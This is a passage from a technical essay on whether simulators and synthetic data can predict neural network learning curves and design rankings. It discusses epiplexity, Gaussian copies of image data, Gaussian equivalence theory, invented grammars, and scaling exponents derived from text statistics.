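The programs for the three rules differ by at most eight bits. Running them takes about 48 table lookups per output cell, whereas training a network with a million parameters takes about 6 million operations per token. A researcher can therefore generate unlimited, perfectly faithful training data for these rules with very little compute.

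But the researcher can't work out the learning curve by reading the program. The three rules are equally short, and Finzi and colleagues had to train networks to get the curves. Stephen Wolfram's older classification, which sorts such rules by their visible behaviour, puts these three in different classes, but it doesn't predict how fast a network's loss will fall. So the first reply removes the difficulty of building the generator, but the researcher still has to do the training run.

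### Strategies that the generator does not contain

Finzi and colleagues ran two further experiments in which the generator deletes some of the information it used. In the first, they ran rule 30 for only 4 steps on 32 cells, few enough for a network to learn to compute. They then hid the first h cells of the starting state, with h between 0 and 5, and trained the network to predict the final state.

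The generator only has to delete h bits to hide the cells, but the network has to work out which of the 2ʰ possible starting states fits the output it has seen so far. Its loss eventually settled at h bits per example, equal to the uncertainty about the hidden cells. The computation needed to reach that level grew exponentially with h, as it would if the network ran every candidate state through the rule and eliminated those that did not fit. The measured epiplexity also grew with h.

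The second experiment used Markov chains, sources in which the probability of the next symbol depends only on the current one. For each sequence, the generator drew a new table of probabilities for eight symbols, with one row for each current symbol, and used it to generate 512 symbols. The network was given the sequence and the table with h of its eight rows missing. Because each table was new, the network could not memorise the missing rows and had to estimate them from the sequence, much as the counting learner estimates the frequencies of three words.

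The network first learned to use the rows it was given, and later to estimate the missing ones. With one to seven rows missing, its final loss matched the lowest possible loss for a model that does both. Measured epiplexity was also higher in these cases than when the network had the whole table or none of it. The generator never estimates anything, so the network learned a strategy that was not in the program that produced its data.

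These experiments are good evidence that a learner can acquire a skill the generator lacks, but weaker evidence about how much more the learner must contain. A programmer could write the search through 2ʰ candidates as a short loop around the original rule, and counting transitions takes only a few lines. The measured epiplexity describes how much the networks learned, but a shorter program might predict just as well.

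Finzi and colleagues suspect, but do not prove, that the gap has no general limit. If there were a limit, then for every program G that turns random bits into data, the data's epiplexity would be at most |G| plus some constant, for any observer with slightly more time than G needs. They do prove that epiplexity can grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the data's length, assuming that one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse). That theorem doesn't settle the question, because the program in the proof stores a secret key much longer than the epiplexity it guarantees.

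### When more computation leads to a simpler model

The gap can also shrink as the learner gets more computation. In another experiment, Finzi and colleagues trained networks to predict the state of rule 54 after 64 steps. Some networks predicted the final state directly, and others wrote out the state every four steps. With little compute, the direct networks did better, and the epiplexity rose as they learned more patterns. Above a certain amount of compute, the step-by-step networks suddenly did better, and the epiplexity fell sharply. The step-by-step networks had probably learned to apply the rule itself.

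*Financial Epiplexity* (2026) sketches a general argument for this rise and fall. An observer with very little computing power finds nothing in the output of a short rule. One with a moderate amount benefits from storing a library of common patterns, which can be far longer than the rule. One with enough to recover the rule and its starting state no longer needs the library. So even a researcher who has the exact program can't assume that a small learner and a large one will learn the same thing from its output.

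Chess is a larger example. Its rules fit into a few hundred bytes. Minimax, a short program that considers every possible continuation, would play perfectly, but the time it needs grows exponentially with the size of the board. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned from only the rules and games against itself, and its networks have tens of millions of parameters. Finzi and colleagues argue that AlphaZero shows computation can create information that a player with limited time can use.

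AlphaZero is a less convincing example of data that is easy to simulate. Its training games came from its own network, which chose moves with the help of a search, so generating games from a late stage of training requires a network that already plays at that level. A short program can describe the whole process, but running that program means training the network.

### Nobody has the program for human text

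A defender of the objection can accept all these results and point out that the researchers wrote the rules for the automata and the Markov chains before they generated any data. Nobody has such rules for human text. Finzi and colleagues largely agree. They think a much simpler program might be able to model natural data, for instance by simulating the laws of physics from which people and their writing emerged, but they expect it to need more computation than any real observer could perform.

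Finding an unknown program also takes a lot of computation. Levin search, which works through possible programs by length and running time, takes about 2^|p| × t(p) steps to find a program p that is |p| bits long and runs for t(p) steps. For a program of only 100 bits, 2^|p| alone is about 10³⁰, or about 100,000 times the 10²⁵ operations that Finzi and colleagues give as the training compute of Meta's Llama 3 70B.

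Faster methods exist, but they miss some programs. *The program is still there* (2026) describes a system that looked for programs behind integer sequences and cellular automata, and found them for 606 of 2,095 distinct targets. The paper also proves that if one-way functions exist, every polynomial-time method must miss some programs.

Kearns and colleagues similarly showed that if one-way functions exist, some sources have small, fast generators that no efficient algorithm can learn to imitate from their output. This holds even if the algorithm only has to generate samples, not compute their probabilities. Xiao, in *Learning to create is as hard as learning to appreciate*, shows that if learning to classify examples from an efficiently sampled source is hard in general, then learning to generate is hard too. So knowing that a short program exists doesn't help a researcher who has only its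 output. These are worst-case results, and human text may be easier, as the OR circuits were.

The generators that researchers use for text also lack the mystery author's advantage of knowing the murderer in advance. A language model writes by sampling from its own predictions, so unless its instructions name the murderer, it has to do much the same inference as a reader when it reaches the name.

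A researcher can restore some of the advantage by giving the generator information that the learner won't see. A model given an encyclopedia article can write a question and copy the answer from it, while a learner that later sees only the question has to remember the answer. But the generator still needs to know how people ask questions, and a mystery author still needs to know how people lie, quarrel and leave traces. Similarly, graphics software can render a scene, but someone still has to know which objects occur together in real kitchens and streets, and how often.

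Finzi and colleagues estimate how much there is to know about text, using a formula for epiplexity that they derive from scaling laws (equations for how loss falls with model size and data). With their constants for language, the formula gives about 9 × 10¹⁰ bits, or 11 gigabytes, for a trillion tokens of text and unlimited compute. This uses the simpler of their two methods, which often gives results several times larger than the rigorous one. It also measures what networks absorb, which, as with the automata, may be far more than the source contains. Still, nobody has a generator that produces faithful general text without learning most of this information from human writing.

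Premise 4 is therefore false as a general claim about how much a generator must contain. It remains plausible for human text, because the only good generators available are predictors, but no theorem rules out a simpler generator.

Short programs can still teach a network something useful for text. *PRECOCIAL* (2026) compares 26 data-generating programs, some of them found by automated search. Networks were trained on a program's output and then fine-tuned for 10,000 steps. They generally reached a lower loss on Wikipedia articles if the program's output had higher epiplexity (a rank correlation of −0.64). The output's time-bounded entropy did not predict this loss. Epiplexity was less reliable for ranking programs within a single search. It is a promising way to choose data for the first stage of training, but high epiplexity doesn't make a program a model of Wikipedia.

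Some corpora combine human choices with exact rules. Finzi and colleagues trained networks on games people had played on the chess site Lichess, in two formats. In one, the moves came before the final board position, so a network could work out the position by playing through the moves. In the other, the position came first, and the network had to infer the moves that led to it. The second format led to higher loss but also higher epiplexity, and networks trained on it were later better at judging who was ahead, though no better at solving chess puzzles. A short program can compute the final position of any game exactly, but simulating the whole corpus would also require a model of how people choose their moves.

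## Second reply: simulators that copy only some of the statistics

A researcher who can't write down the process behind a corpus can still measure some of its statistics and build a generator that copies only those. Such a partial simulator challenges premise 3, which says a generator must reproduce every pattern the learner would pick up. If the learner uses only simple patterns during the period under study, the generator may not need to copy the others.

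To build such a simulator, a researcher chooses some statistics, measures them on real data, and samples from the most random (highest-entropy) distribution that matches them, so that the copy has no structure beyond what those statistics imply. If the statistics are the means and covariances of pixels, this distribution is a Gaussian, the bell curve extended to many dimensions. If they are the frequencies of adjacent pairs of tokens, it is a Markov chain, which draws each token based on the one before. A researcher can also skip the measuring and generate data from an invented grammar, choosing at random which rules to apply.

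### A Gaussian copy of two pixels

Suppose each image in a class has just two pixels, one above the other. In half of the images the top pixel is white (1) and the bottom one is black (0), and in the other half it is the other way round. Each pixel has a mean of 1/2 and a variance of 1/4. The product of the two pixels is always 0, so their covariance is 0 − 1/2 × 1/2 = −1/4. To sample from a Gaussian with the same means, variances and covariance, a program draws a number z from the standard bell curve, then sets the top pixel to 1/2 + z/2 and the bottom pixel to 1/2 − z/2.

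The copy keeps the average brightness of each pixel and the rule that the two pixels' values add up to 1, but loses the fact that every pixel is either black or white. The most likely copy is a pair of identical greys, which never occurs in the real class. About 32% of copies contain an impossible brightness, below 0 or above 1.

Sometimes the lost information is all that separates two classes. Suppose images have three pixels, and one class contains every image with an even number of black pixels while the other contains every image with an odd number. In both classes, each pixel is black half the time, and any two pixels are both black a quarter of the time. The classes therefore have the same means and covariances, so their Gaussian copies are identical, and no amount of training on those copies would teach a learner to tell the classes apart.

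Real images need much larger summaries. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, uses 3,072 numbers per image. A Gaussian copy of one class needs 3,072 means and about 4.7 million variances and covariances. A computer can collect these in one pass through the images without training anything. The third-order statistics, which relate three pixel values at a time, number about 4.8 billion per class. The 5,000 training images in a class contain only about 15 million numbers, which is far too few to estimate them all.

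### Which statistics networks use first

*SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity* (2019) reported that networks first learn an essentially linear classifier and become more complex later. Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, asked which features of the data drive this progression. They first analysed a single artificial neuron that had to separate two classes of points. Its weights initially lined up with the difference between the class means, then turned towards Fisher's linear discriminant, which multiplies that difference by the inverse of the covariance within the classes. Fourth-order statistics pushed the weights towards the best solution only after that. Because the neuron's boundary was always straight, its function did not become more complex as it came to rely on more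 complex statistics.

For larger networks, the team made copies of CIFAR-10. The simplest useful copy was a mixture of ten Gaussians, each with the mean and covariance of one class. They trained one ResNet18, a common image network, on real images and another on this copy, starting both from the same weights, and tested both on real images. The two networks had the same accuracy for about 50 steps, or 6,400 images, an eighth of one pass through the training set. With copies made by two full generative models, the accuracies stayed the same for about 1,000 and 2,000 steps.

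The same order appeared in a two-layer network, two other convolutional networks and a vision transformer. It also appeared in a ResNet18 pretrained on ImageNet, a much larger image collection, so it isn't just a result of starting from random weights. The two-layer network eventually did better after training on the Gaussian copy than on one of the generative copies. Exact means and covariances apparently helped such a simple network more than approximate higher-order structure did.

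The two generative copies presumably differed from each other, and from the real images, in their third-order statistics, but training on them gave the same accuracy long after the Gaussian copy had fallen behind. Refinetti and colleagues infer that only part of the higher-order structure matters at that stage. So a partial simulator could perhaps leave out much of the structure beyond covariances, if someone knew which part to keep.

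However, the team found the points of divergence by training on the real data, which is the run a simulator is supposed to replace. A researcher without that run could compare two copies of different quality and stop trusting the weaker one when their curves separate, but this would not show when the better copy fails.

Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, reversed the experiment. They trained networks on real images and tested them on artificial ones at many points during training. Some test images came from distributions that matched only the chosen statistics of a class. Others were real images that the team had edited as little as possible to give them the means and covariances of another class, so that an image of a bird, for instance, had the statistics of truck images.

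If a network relies on those statistics, it should call the edited bird a truck. One family of networks, ConvNeXt V2, gave the new label more than 40% of the time after 1,024 steps, compared with 10% by chance. On some datasets, networks early in training were more accurate on images with independently drawn pixels than on real ones. Later in training the effect faded, and accuracy on the artificial images often fell below chance. Network size made little difference. The decline was small for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, probably because means and covariances are enough to produce recognisable digits. Images generated the same way from CIFAR-10 are coloured noise with no recognisable objects.

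### The same test on text

Belrose and colleagues prove that the means and covariances of words correspond to word frequencies. They represent each token as a list of zeros with a single 1 in the place reserved for that token. The average of an entry is the frequency of one token at one position, and the average product of two entries is how often two tokens occur together at two given positions. In general, the statistics of order n are frequencies of groups of n tokens. A table of adjacent pairs therefore contains only part of the second-order information, because it leaves out pairs separated by other words. The team also left those pairs out of its experiments because including them would have taken too much memory.

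Belrose and colleagues tested Pythia, a family of language models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, on text sampled from frequency tables of single tokens and of adjacent pairs. The models' loss on this text reached a low point between training steps 64 and 256, then rose until about step 1,024. In the larger models, it later fell again. By then, these models could infer a passage's statistics from the passage itself, an ability known as in-context learning. The researchers think this ability caused the second fall. Their evidence is a correlation in time, since loss began to decrease over the course of a passage at about the same point in training.

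This evidence supports the reply only for the very beginning of language training, and only indirectly, because these models trained on real text throughout. An equivalent of the CIFAR-10 experiment would be to train a language model on the word-pair copy and compare its loss on real text, step by step, with that of a model trained on the original.

### Learning curves calculated from covariances

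Partial simulators are more attractive if the researcher can calculate the learning curve from the chosen statistics without training the learner. The main tool for this is Gaussian equivalence, the principle that some learners have the same error on complicated data as on Gaussian data with the same means and covariances.

*The Gaussian equivalence of generative models for learning with shallow neural networks* (Goldt, Loureiro and colleagues, 2020) explains when to expect this. In a two-layer network, the input affects the output only through a few weighted sums, one for each hidden unit. If each sum adds up thousands of weakly correlated pixels, it tends to follow a bell curve even when the pixels don't, for the same reason that the total of many dice does. We write λ for the learner's sums and ν for those of the "teacher" network that supplies the correct labels. The learner's average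 squared error then depends on the input data only through the averages of λλ, λν and νν. If each network has two hidden units, there are ten of these averages, however many pixels the images have.

The theorem applies only when the number of pixels is very large compared with the number of hidden units, the inputs are only weakly correlated, and the teacher's weights are random. It covers images made by a single-layer generator. For deep generators, the result is a conjecture, supported by experiments in which the calculated error matched simulations on images from generators trained on CIFAR-10. But random teachers label images very differently from people, so we can learn little about real labels from these results.

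Loureiro, Gerbelot and colleagues (2021), in *Learning curves of generic features maps for realistic datasets*, went further by measuring the covariances directly and allowing more realistic teachers. Their learner is the last layer of a network. The earlier layers stay fixed and turn each image into a list of numbers, its features. The theory treats these features, together with the features that the teacher uses, as one large Gaussian vector. From the covariances, the amount of training data and the loss function, a set of equations gives q, the variance of the learner's output, and m, its covariance with the teacher's output. If ρ is the variance of the teacher's output, the errors are:

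Mean squared error = ρ + q − 2m

Share of wrong yes-or-no answers = arccos(m/√(ρq))/π

For example, if ρ and q are both 1 and m is 0.8, the squared error is 0.4 and the learner gets about 20% of yes-or-no answers wrong. Solving the equations for each amount of data gives the learning curve.

The first realistic test used images from a GAN trained on CIFAR-10. A network trained on real CIFAR-10 images, with about 75% accuracy, supplied the labels. The team trained a second network on the GAN images and froze it at four stages of training to get the learner's features. They then trained a new last layer on each set of features by logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no labels. The calculated curves agreed very well with the measured ones at all four stages.

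The theory also worked on real images when the learner used ridge regression, which minimises squared error with a penalty on large weights. The tasks were to separate odd from even digits in MNIST, and clothes worn above the waist from clothes worn below it in Fashion-MNIST. The theory also predicted the sharp peak in test error when the learner has just enough parameters to fit its training data exactly. Loureiro and colleagues explain that ridge regression depends only on second-order statistics, so the images don't have to be Gaussian.

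The match failed on Fashion-MNIST when the error measure was the share of wrong answers instead of the squared error. It also failed for logistic regression trained to separate animals from everything else in greyscale CIFAR-10 photographs. The theory predicted logistic regression well on GAN images, but on the real photographs the learner's outputs had tails that the Gaussian model did not predict. A theory's success on generated data is therefore poor evidence that it will work on real data, since the generator may have removed the structure that would make it fail.

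The successes are also partly circular. The team estimated the covariances from all 70,000 images to predict what a learner would do with a smaller sample. In the Fashion-MNIST test, the features came from a network that had already trained on the full dataset, so the calculation predicted only the retraining of the last layer. The MNIST test is more favourable because it included random features and a fixed mathematical transform, neither of which requires training.

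### What has to be added to a Gaussian

Wen, Hu and colleagues (2025) showed in *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it* that Gaussian equivalence can fail even for artificial data and fixed features. They studied networks whose first layer keeps its random starting weights, with the number of features and the number of training examples both growing as the square of the number of inputs. They compared two targets for which the Gaussian theory predicts identical errors. One depended on a single direction in the input (one weighted sum of the inputs), and the other was spread over many directions. The theory was right about the spread-out target but wrong about the single-direction target whenever either training or testing used anything other than squared error.

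Their repair keeps the Gaussian model and adds a small non-Gaussian part along the direction that determines the target. They prove that this predicts the errors correctly for a large class of targets. This is encouraging for partial simulators, since a few well-chosen additions can replace a full description of the data. But the researcher has to know which direction matters, which is easy when they invented the target. For real photographs, a large part of what a network learns when it trains all its layers is which directions are important.

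Batterman and Woodward, two philosophers of science, argue in *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) that image classification depends on correlations among more than two pixels. They compare this to heat conduction in layered materials. If half the layers have a conductivity of 1 and the other half have a conductivity of 9, the material's conductivity is 5 along the layers but only 1.8 across them. This difference can't be determined from the proportions of the two kinds of layer alone.

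Some of their evidence is weaker than they suggest. They point out that the eigenvalues of image covariance matrices (which show how the variation is divided among patterns of pixels) follow a power law, unlike those of uncorrelated noise. But a covariance matrix is a second-order statistic, so a Gaussian copy would have the same eigenvalues. The early failure of the Gaussian copy of CIFAR-10 is much better evidence for their conclusion.

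### Invented grammars and random walks

Tables of neighbouring tokens treat text as a flat sequence, but sentences contain phrases, which contain words. The Random Hierarchy Model, which Francesco Cagnetta, Matthieu Wyart and other physicists introduced in 2023, produces this kind of nesting with an invented grammar. Each class label expands into a short string of symbols, each of those symbols expands into another short string, and so on for a fixed number of levels. Every symbol has several interchangeable expansions, and the generator picks one at random. No two symbols share an expansion.

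Suppose a grammar has eight labels, three levels, eight symbols at each level and four expansions per symbol, each two symbols long. It has only 96 rules. Each string has eight symbols and takes seven random choices, so the grammar can produce 4⁷ = 16,384 strings for each label, or 131,072 in total. In the inventors' experiments, the number of examples that a deep convolutional network needed grew roughly as the number of labels times the number of expansions raised to the number of levels, which here would be 8 × 4³ = 512. The network needs so few because interchangeable expansions have the same correlation with the label, so it can group them one level at a time.

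Deep structure can therefore affect simple statistics, and a learner can use those statistics to find the rest of the structure. If a simulator copied only those statistics, the learner would begin the same way but have no deeper structure to find. The model's random rules also don't correspond to anything in English, so it can explain how a network might learn nested structure, but it doesn't predict how fast a network will learn from a particular corpus.

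In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) removed almost all structure from the data. They were testing the common suggestion that loss falls as a power law because text itself is full of power laws, such as the one relating a word's frequency to its rank. They built a random graph of about 8,000 points joined by 50,000 links, with no power laws in it. They then generated sequences by walking along randomly chosen links and trained small transformers to predict the next point. The loss still fell as a power law, both with more data and with larger models.

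They then trained the same kind of two-layer transformer on increasingly realistic text. They sampled the simplest text from a table of adjacent token pairs in FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. The next two came from one-layer and two-layer transformers trained on the same collection, and the last was the real text.

| Training data | Scaling exponent for data | Exponent for model size | Approximate loss floor (nats) |
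|---|---|---|---|
| Random walks on a graph | 0.75 | 1.03 | 2.6 |
| Text from a table of token pairs | 0.55 | 0.98 | 5.40 |
| Text from a one-layer transformer | 0.47 | 0.55 | 4.04 |
| Text from a two-layer transformer | 0.46 | 0.50 | 3.81 |
| Real text | 0.41 | 0.50 | 3.18 |

The floor for the random walks follows from the graph, in which each point has about 13 neighbours. The other floors are rough estimates from fitted curves.

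Power laws fitted the data curves far better than exponentials, with an average squared error about 15 times smaller for real text, 24 times smaller for the random walks and nearly 400 times smaller for the token-pair text. A researcher who knew only that a simulator produced a power law could therefore not tell whether it contained English or a random graph. Reproducing the shape of a learning curve is very weak evidence that a simulator is faithful, because unfaithful ones produce the same shape.

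The exponents are somewhat more informative, but the data exponent for real text varied by about 0.09 in either direction across model sizes, more than the difference between real text and the output of the two-layer transformer. The loss floors separate the kinds of text much better. At its floor, a model of the token-pair text is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 220 equally likely tokens, compared with 24 for real text. A simulator could therefore get the exponent nearly right and still be useless for predicting the loss.

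Barkeshli and colleagues also warn that their fits depend on the range of data they include, and that a better search over training settings might change the exponents or even remove the power law for model size. On real text, that exponent was 0.50 with one method of scaling the network's parameters and 0.35 with another, although the length of the passages also changed. The data exponent of 0.41 is far above the 0.141 and 0.185 that Cagnetta and colleagues obtained for other corpora. With an exponent of 0.41, cutting a generator's excess loss to a tenth would take fewer than 300 times as much data, rather than hundreds of thousands or millions of times as much. This makes the earlier multiples even less certain, though they may still be right because the corpora, networks and fitting methods all differ.

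### Rare pairs and late abilities

Premise 3 is false early in training, when even a Gaussian copy of the data can give the right accuracy. It is also false for ridge regression on fixed features, where covariances may be enough to predict most of the learning curve. An experiment on how a new optimiser behaves in its first few dozen steps could probably use a Gaussian copy, but an experiment on how well a fully trained language model reasons could not.

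Rare patterns are difficult even for a simulator that records only pairs. Barkeshli and colleagues counted about 130 million distinct pairs in a 10-billion-token sample of FineWeb-Edu. To keep the computation manageable, they removed every pair that occurred five times or fewer, which left about 33 million. The discarded pairs make up less than 5% of the text but about three-quarters of the distinct pairs. Removing them hardly affects predictions of average loss early in training, but it matters a lot for questions about rare names or technical terms, which are largely what a model is still learning late in training.

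Some abilities also depend on structure that no table of pairs can represent. If a novel introduces a character with an unusual name, the name will probably appear again, and a model that can use the earlier pages will predict it better. In text sampled from a fixed table, earlier pages don't help predict the next word once the current word is known. A learner trained on that text would do best by memorising the table and would gain nothing from in-context learning. The Markov chains of Finzi and colleagues did reward in-context learning, because each sequence came from a new table. A researcher would have to know that this ability was important and build in the structure that rewards it before the simulator could show when a learner acquires the ability.

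## Third reply: fidelity only to the question being asked

A researcher rarely needs to know everything about a future training run. The researcher with the new position encoding wants to know whether it lowers the loss, and perhaps by how much. Someone planning to buy more text wants to know how quickly the loss would fall with more of it. The answer to such a question is only a sign, a ranking or an exponent. Supporters of targeted fidelity argue that a simulator needs to be accurate only in whatever could change the answer. They therefore reject premise 2, which requires a prediction to get the full learning curve and all the final abilities right.

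Identifying the better of two designs takes one bit of information, and ranking 21 designs takes about 65 bits, whereas the formula of Finzi and colleagues gives about 9 × 10¹⁰ bits for what networks could absorb from a trillion tokens of text. But a small answer can still depend on a lot of detail. For example, it takes one bit to say whether a long binary string contains an odd number of 1s, but changing any digit reverses the answer. Targeted fidelity therefore helps only with questions whose answers stay the same when most of the data's structure changes, and someone has to find out which questions those are.

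### Errors that cancel

Suppose designs A and B would reach losses L_A and L_B on real data, and a simulator's estimates are too high by e_A and e_B. The simulated gap is then:

(L_A + e_A) − (L_B + e_B) = (L_A − L_B) + (e_A − e_B)

The simulator picks the right design whenever e_A and e_B differ by less than the true gap. It doesn't matter how large the two errors are, so long as they are similar. Here is an example in which B is truly better by 0.02 nats:

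| | Loss of A | Loss of B | B's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real data | 3.020 | 3.000 | 0.020 |
| Simulator with errors of 0.300 and 0.310 | 3.320 | 3.310 | 0.010 |
| Simulator with errors of 0.300 and 0.330 | 3.320 | 3.330 | −0.010 |

The errors in the middle row are at least fifteen times the true gap, yet the simulator still picks B. In the last row the error on B is only 0.02 larger, and the simulator picks A. If the larger error had been on A, it would have exaggerated B's lead and the simulator would still have picked B, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

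The errors cancel when the structure missing from the simulator would have helped both designs about equally, but not when one design is better because it uses that structure. If B's advantage is that it remembers earlier pages better, that advantage won't show up on text sampled from a table of word pairs.

The researcher also doesn't know the true gap, so can't check the condition directly. But they can run the simulator on designs whose real losses are already known and see how much its errors vary. If the errors usually differ by less than 0.015 nats, a simulated lead of 0.05 is probably real, while a lead of 0.01 is little evidence of a real one. A full ranking is harder, because 21 designs form 210 pairs and the simulator has to order even the closest pairs correctly.

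### An exponent from two statistics

For some questions, a researcher may not need artificial data. Cagnetta and colleagues, whose exponents were the basis for the earlier estimate of how much data a better generator would need, use two measured properties of text to calculate how fast loss falls as the amount of data grows.

One is how much a longer context helps. Let Hₙ be the uncertainty about the next token that remains for a perfect predictor who has seen the n tokens before it. As n grows, Hₙ falls towards a floor, H∞. Cagnetta and colleagues assume that it does so as a power law:

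Hₙ − H∞ ∝ n^(−γ)

The other is how strongly tokens n places apart are related. For every pair of tokens, they take the probability of finding the two n places apart and subtract what it would be if the tokens were independent. These differences form a square table whose largest singular value measures the strength of its strongest pattern. They assume this value falls as n^(−β).

The exponent follows in four steps, ignoring constant factors:

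1. In a sample of P tokens, chance alone produces apparent correlations of about P^(−1/2).
2. A learner can detect the relation between tokens n places apart only if n^(−β) is larger than this noise, which requires P to exceed n^(2β). With P tokens, it can therefore look back over a horizon of about n* = P^(1/(2β)) tokens.
3. If the learner makes nearly perfect use of the tokens within this horizon and no use of those beyond it, its excess loss is H at the horizon minus H∞, which is proportional to (n*)^(−γ).
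4. Substituting the horizon from step 2 gives an excess loss proportional to P^(−γ/(2β)).

The scaling exponent is therefore γ/(2β). With the values for TinyStories, doubling the horizon takes about 3.4 times as much data and cuts the excess loss by about 20%.

| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| γ (uncertainty) | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
| β (correlation) | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
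| Predicted exponent, γ/(2β) | 0.185 | 0.141 |
| Predicted range | 0.172–0.198 | 0.116–0.166 |
| Exponent of trained models, first 5 points | 0.177–0.195 | 0.132–0.155 |
| Exponent of trained models, all points (12 and 8) | 0.149–0.175 | 0.147–0.161 |

The match is impressive for a formula with no adjustable parameters. On TinyStories, however, the middle of the fitted range falls from about 0.186 to 0.162 as the fit includes more points. The added points presumably come from larger training sets, which are the ones a forecaster cares about. The networks' limited context may partly explain the drop, since the formula stops applying once the horizon approaches the longest passage a network can read. The drop also makes little practical difference, as a hundredfold increase in data would cut the excess loss by 57% with an exponent of 0.185 and by 53% with 0.162.

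A stricter test treats each context length separately. If the theory is right, rescaling the loss by n^γ and the amount of data by n^(2β) should put the loss curves for different context lengths n on a single line. The curves nearly lined up this way for GPT-2-style networks, with two different position encodings and on both corpora. For a network in the style of Meta's LLaMA trained on TinyStories, the curves matched best when β was about 0.65, well outside the measured range, although the overall loss still fell at a rate compatible with the prediction. Cagnetta and colleagues do not explain this discrepancy.

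Step 3 contains an assumption about the learner as well as the text. Suppose the error from imperfect use of the tokens within the horizon falls as P^(−δ). The overall exponent is then the smaller of δ and γ/(2β), so if the network is slow enough to use the correlations it can detect, δ sets the rate of improvement. The team tested this by measuring how fast a GPT-2-style network approached its final loss on TinyStories for contexts of up to 12 tokens, once the training set was at least ten times larger than the size at which the relevant correlations become detectable. In every case the loss fell faster than the predicted exponent requires. The researchers expect the assumption to fail for shallow networks and for tables of word sequences, because the number of possible contexts grows so quickly with their length. Since the assumption depends on the learner, the team had to train networks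 to establish that the formula applies to them.

### The trained network inside the calculation

β can be measured just by counting pairs of tokens. Cagnetta and colleagues used a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, so there are about 67 million possible pairs at each distance, and a computer can tally those that occur. They fitted γ on TinyStories over contexts of up to 16 tokens. It can't be measured by counting, because there are more than 10⁶² possible contexts of 16 tokens.

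This is why they used the losses of trained networks instead. A network's loss can't be lower than Hₙ, so it gives an upper limit on Hₙ that tightens as the training set grows. For short contexts the losses eventually stopped falling, and the team fitted γ to the losses of the network with the most training data. On WikiText the losses had stopped falling for only the first few context lengths, so that value of γ is based on three points.

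This brings back the circularity on a small scale. To calculate how a network's loss falls with more data, the researcher first needs a well-trained network of much the same kind. Anyone who has trained networks on a series of dataset sizes, as this team did, can also draw a line through the losses and read off the exponent. In these experiments the theory mainly explains the exponent and saves little of the work of measuring it.

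Cagnetta and colleagues also report agreement with infini-gram, a program that predicts the next token by finding the longest matching context in a corpus and counting what follows. This would be valuable independent support, because infini-gram involves no trained network. But they don't publish a separate value of γ from it or describe the comparison in their appendix on the experiments, so it is hard to judge how strong the support is.

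One possible way out is to derive the exponent from word counts alone, as Dębowski (2026) does in *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis*. He starts from Zipf's law, the power law relating a word's frequency to its rank. From it he derives the rate at which new words appear in a growing text, then the way uncertainty falls with context, and finally the scaling law. Cagnetta and colleagues consider his model of text highly stylised and doubt that it captures long-range dependencies. Zipf's law also can't be the whole explanation, since Barkeshli and colleagues found power-law learning on random graphs without it.

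The calculation could save a lot of compute even though it uses a trained network. Because γ barely depends on the architecture, one network can help forecast several others. It can also be trained on less data than the predicted run, because short contexts settle early. The team's largest GPT-2-style runs took about two days on one GPU. If the same power laws held for web-sized corpora, a run that size could provide the exponent for one costing millions.

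Nobody has shown that they hold that far. The horizon in these experiments covered only a few sentences, while current models process passages of more than 100,000 tokens. On WikiText, the strength of the correlations already follows a second power law at longer distances, and the published β describes only the first. If β is different at those distances, the exponent for larger datasets would be different too.

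### What an exponent can't rank

If the excess loss is K × P^(−a), the exponent a determines how fast the loss falls as P grows, but designs with the same exponent can still have different losses because their prefactors K differ. The researcher with the new position encoding is probably asking about K. Cagnetta and colleagues suggest that a broad class of deep networks may have the same exponent on a given corpus and differ, perhaps substantially, in their prefactors. In that case their theory can't rank the designs in that class.

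When the exponent is small, a small reduction in the prefactor K can save a lot of data. With an exponent of 0.185, a design whose K is 10% lower reaches the same excess loss with 43% less data. The exponent is still useful for converting a measured improvement in loss into an amount of data saved, but the improvement has to be measured separately.

The theory also covers only training runs limited by data. For each dataset size, the team tuned the training settings and checked whether larger networks would do better. Their GPT-2-style networks passed over the same text 8 to 20 times. A laboratory with plenty of text but few processors would need an exponent for compute, which also depends on network size.

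### Small tasks instead of a model of the corpus

Researchers who want to rank designs have gone further, testing each design on a few small exercises without trying to reproduce even a corpus's word pairs or grammar. *Mechanistic Design and Scaling of Hybrid Architectures* (Poli, Thomas and colleagues, 2024) uses six exercises that take only minutes of training. In one, a sequence lists pairs of symbols, such as a–b, d–e and f–g, and later repeats a, to which the network has to respond with b. The pairs change from one sequence to the next, so the network has to look them up rather than memorise them. One variant adds irrelevant symbols, and another makes the first item in each pair several symbols long. The other three exercises test whether a network can copy selected symbols, compress a sequence into a single token, and memorise a fixed set of pairs.

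The team tested 21 designs, each with only two blocks of layers. They tuned the training settings for each design and gave all those without attention the same amount of memory, so that none could do well simply by storing more. For the comparison condition, this removes one reason the error might differ between designs. They then trained more than 500 language models of 70 million to 7 billion parameters on the Pile, a large mixed collection of text, to see whether the small exercises had predicted the results.

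Within one family of designs, better scores on the exercises went with lower loss on the Pile. A series of changes to Hyena, an architecture that replaces attention with long filters, raised its score and lowered its loss, and the relation was close to linear at every compute budget. A comparison of Mamba, which reads text with a fixed-size memory, and a version that alternates Mamba layers with attention showed the same pattern. Across different families the correlation was noisier. The comparison condition would suggest this, because related designs tend to have similar strengths and weaknesses, so their scores on the exercises probably have similar errors.

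These tests also involved fairly large gaps. The best new designs had up to 20% lower perplexity than the strongest existing ones for the same compute. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so a 20% reduction is a gap of about 0.22 nats, eleven times the 0.02-nat gap in the earlier example. A method that can find improvements of this size may not detect the smaller gap.

Hybrids that alternate attention with other layers did best on the exercises, and hybrids also did best on real text. But the exercises couldn't show the best share of attention, which was about a quarter, because a network with two blocks can only have attention in none, half or all of them. The researchers found the right share by training full language models.

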